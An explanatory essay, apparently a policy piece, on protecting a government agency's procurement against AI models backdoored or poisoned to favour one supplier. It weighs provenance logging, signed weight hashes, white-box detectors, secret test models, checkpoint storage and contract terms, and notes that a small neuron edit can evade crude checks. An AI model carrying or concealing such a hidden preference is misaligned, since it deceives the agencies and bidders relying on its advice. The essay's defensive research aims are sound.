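Provenance is the safest investment because it helps with several of the others. Investigators need records to trace a bias to its source, and auditors can compare a model with a trusted earlier version. Provenance also helps detect direct changes to the weights, a danger that Banerjee and Aarne may underrate. They give it low priority because crude changes leave obvious signs, such as many zeros or a sudden rise in errors. An edit to a few neurons, like the one Microsoft's researchers demonstrated, may leave neither sign. A signed hash would still reveal the edit if the developer signed the file beforehand.

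White-box detection is one of the few methods that could find a hidden preference when the training data is gone. It deserves public money because progress is uncertain and few customers would pay for it. Hughes and colleagues have released their backdoored models, so a new group can begin testing without first building hundreds of its own. However, researchers can tune their detectors to a public collection, so a programme also needs secret test models.

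Removing backdoors looks less urgent for most users, because an agency that finds one can switch to another assistant, even if the change is expensive. Removal becomes much more important if the same poisoning has affected every available model, or if a military system can't operate without its current model.

Human review is the only line in the table that also covers a false claim in D's own bid. It is easy to study, because researchers can test review procedures on old tenders with existing models. But at its best it may help less than the other measures, since even a careful reviewer can't correct a false claim without better evidence.

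### What to build first

Some protections cannot be added later. If a developer did not record where its training data came from, it cannot fully reconstruct that information after an incident, because web pages change and suppliers delete files. Before training begins, developers should therefore record each source and date, every change a filter made, and which model wrote any synthetic data. They should also require two people to approve changes to the data or the filters.

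Recording the model itself is harder. During training, the weights change at every step, so there is no approved hash to compare them with. Banerjee and Aarne would ideally keep a copy from each step, but warn that storage would become a bottleneck. A model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Copies from 100,000 steps would take

2 × 100,000 = 200,000 terabytes

Saving a copy of the model at every thousandth training step would take only 200 terabytes, which a large developer can afford. An investigator could then find the 1,000-step span in which a preference for D appeared and examine the data from that span. To check whether that data caused the preference, the developer would want to repeat the span exactly. This is difficult because training involves random choices and rounding differences, and Banerjee and Aarne call for research on making training reproducible.

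A buyer should act before it signs the contract, when it can require signed files or proof of the model version, access to old versions, and a statement of which outside datasets and models the supplier used for fine-tuning. It should also have its name tests and scored tenders ready by then, so that it can compare candidate assistants. These measures use existing methods, and most cost little compared with replacing an assistant that the whole agency depends on.

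Full protection against the most capable states can wait, because much of the necessary technology doesn't exist yet. Banerjee and Aarne would introduce the first level of their standards now and the third only when that technology matures. The agency can also put off buying an expensive backdoor scanner if it keeps a copy of every model it has used. It could scan those copies when a better scanner is available, and review past decisions if it found a backdoor.

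Research on these later defences still has to start early. Nearly seven years passed between the announcement of TrojAI and its final report, and in that time the field moved from image classifiers to models that write software. A programme that begins only after someone discovers a state backdoor would probably deliver results several generations of models too late.

A government research agency with limited money could start by building a secret collection of test models for blind audits. The untampered models should differ in their recommendations, so that a detector can't pass by flagging every model that prefers one supplier. Until such a collection exists, funders have no good way to judge whether a new detector would help an agency choosing between four radio suppliers.
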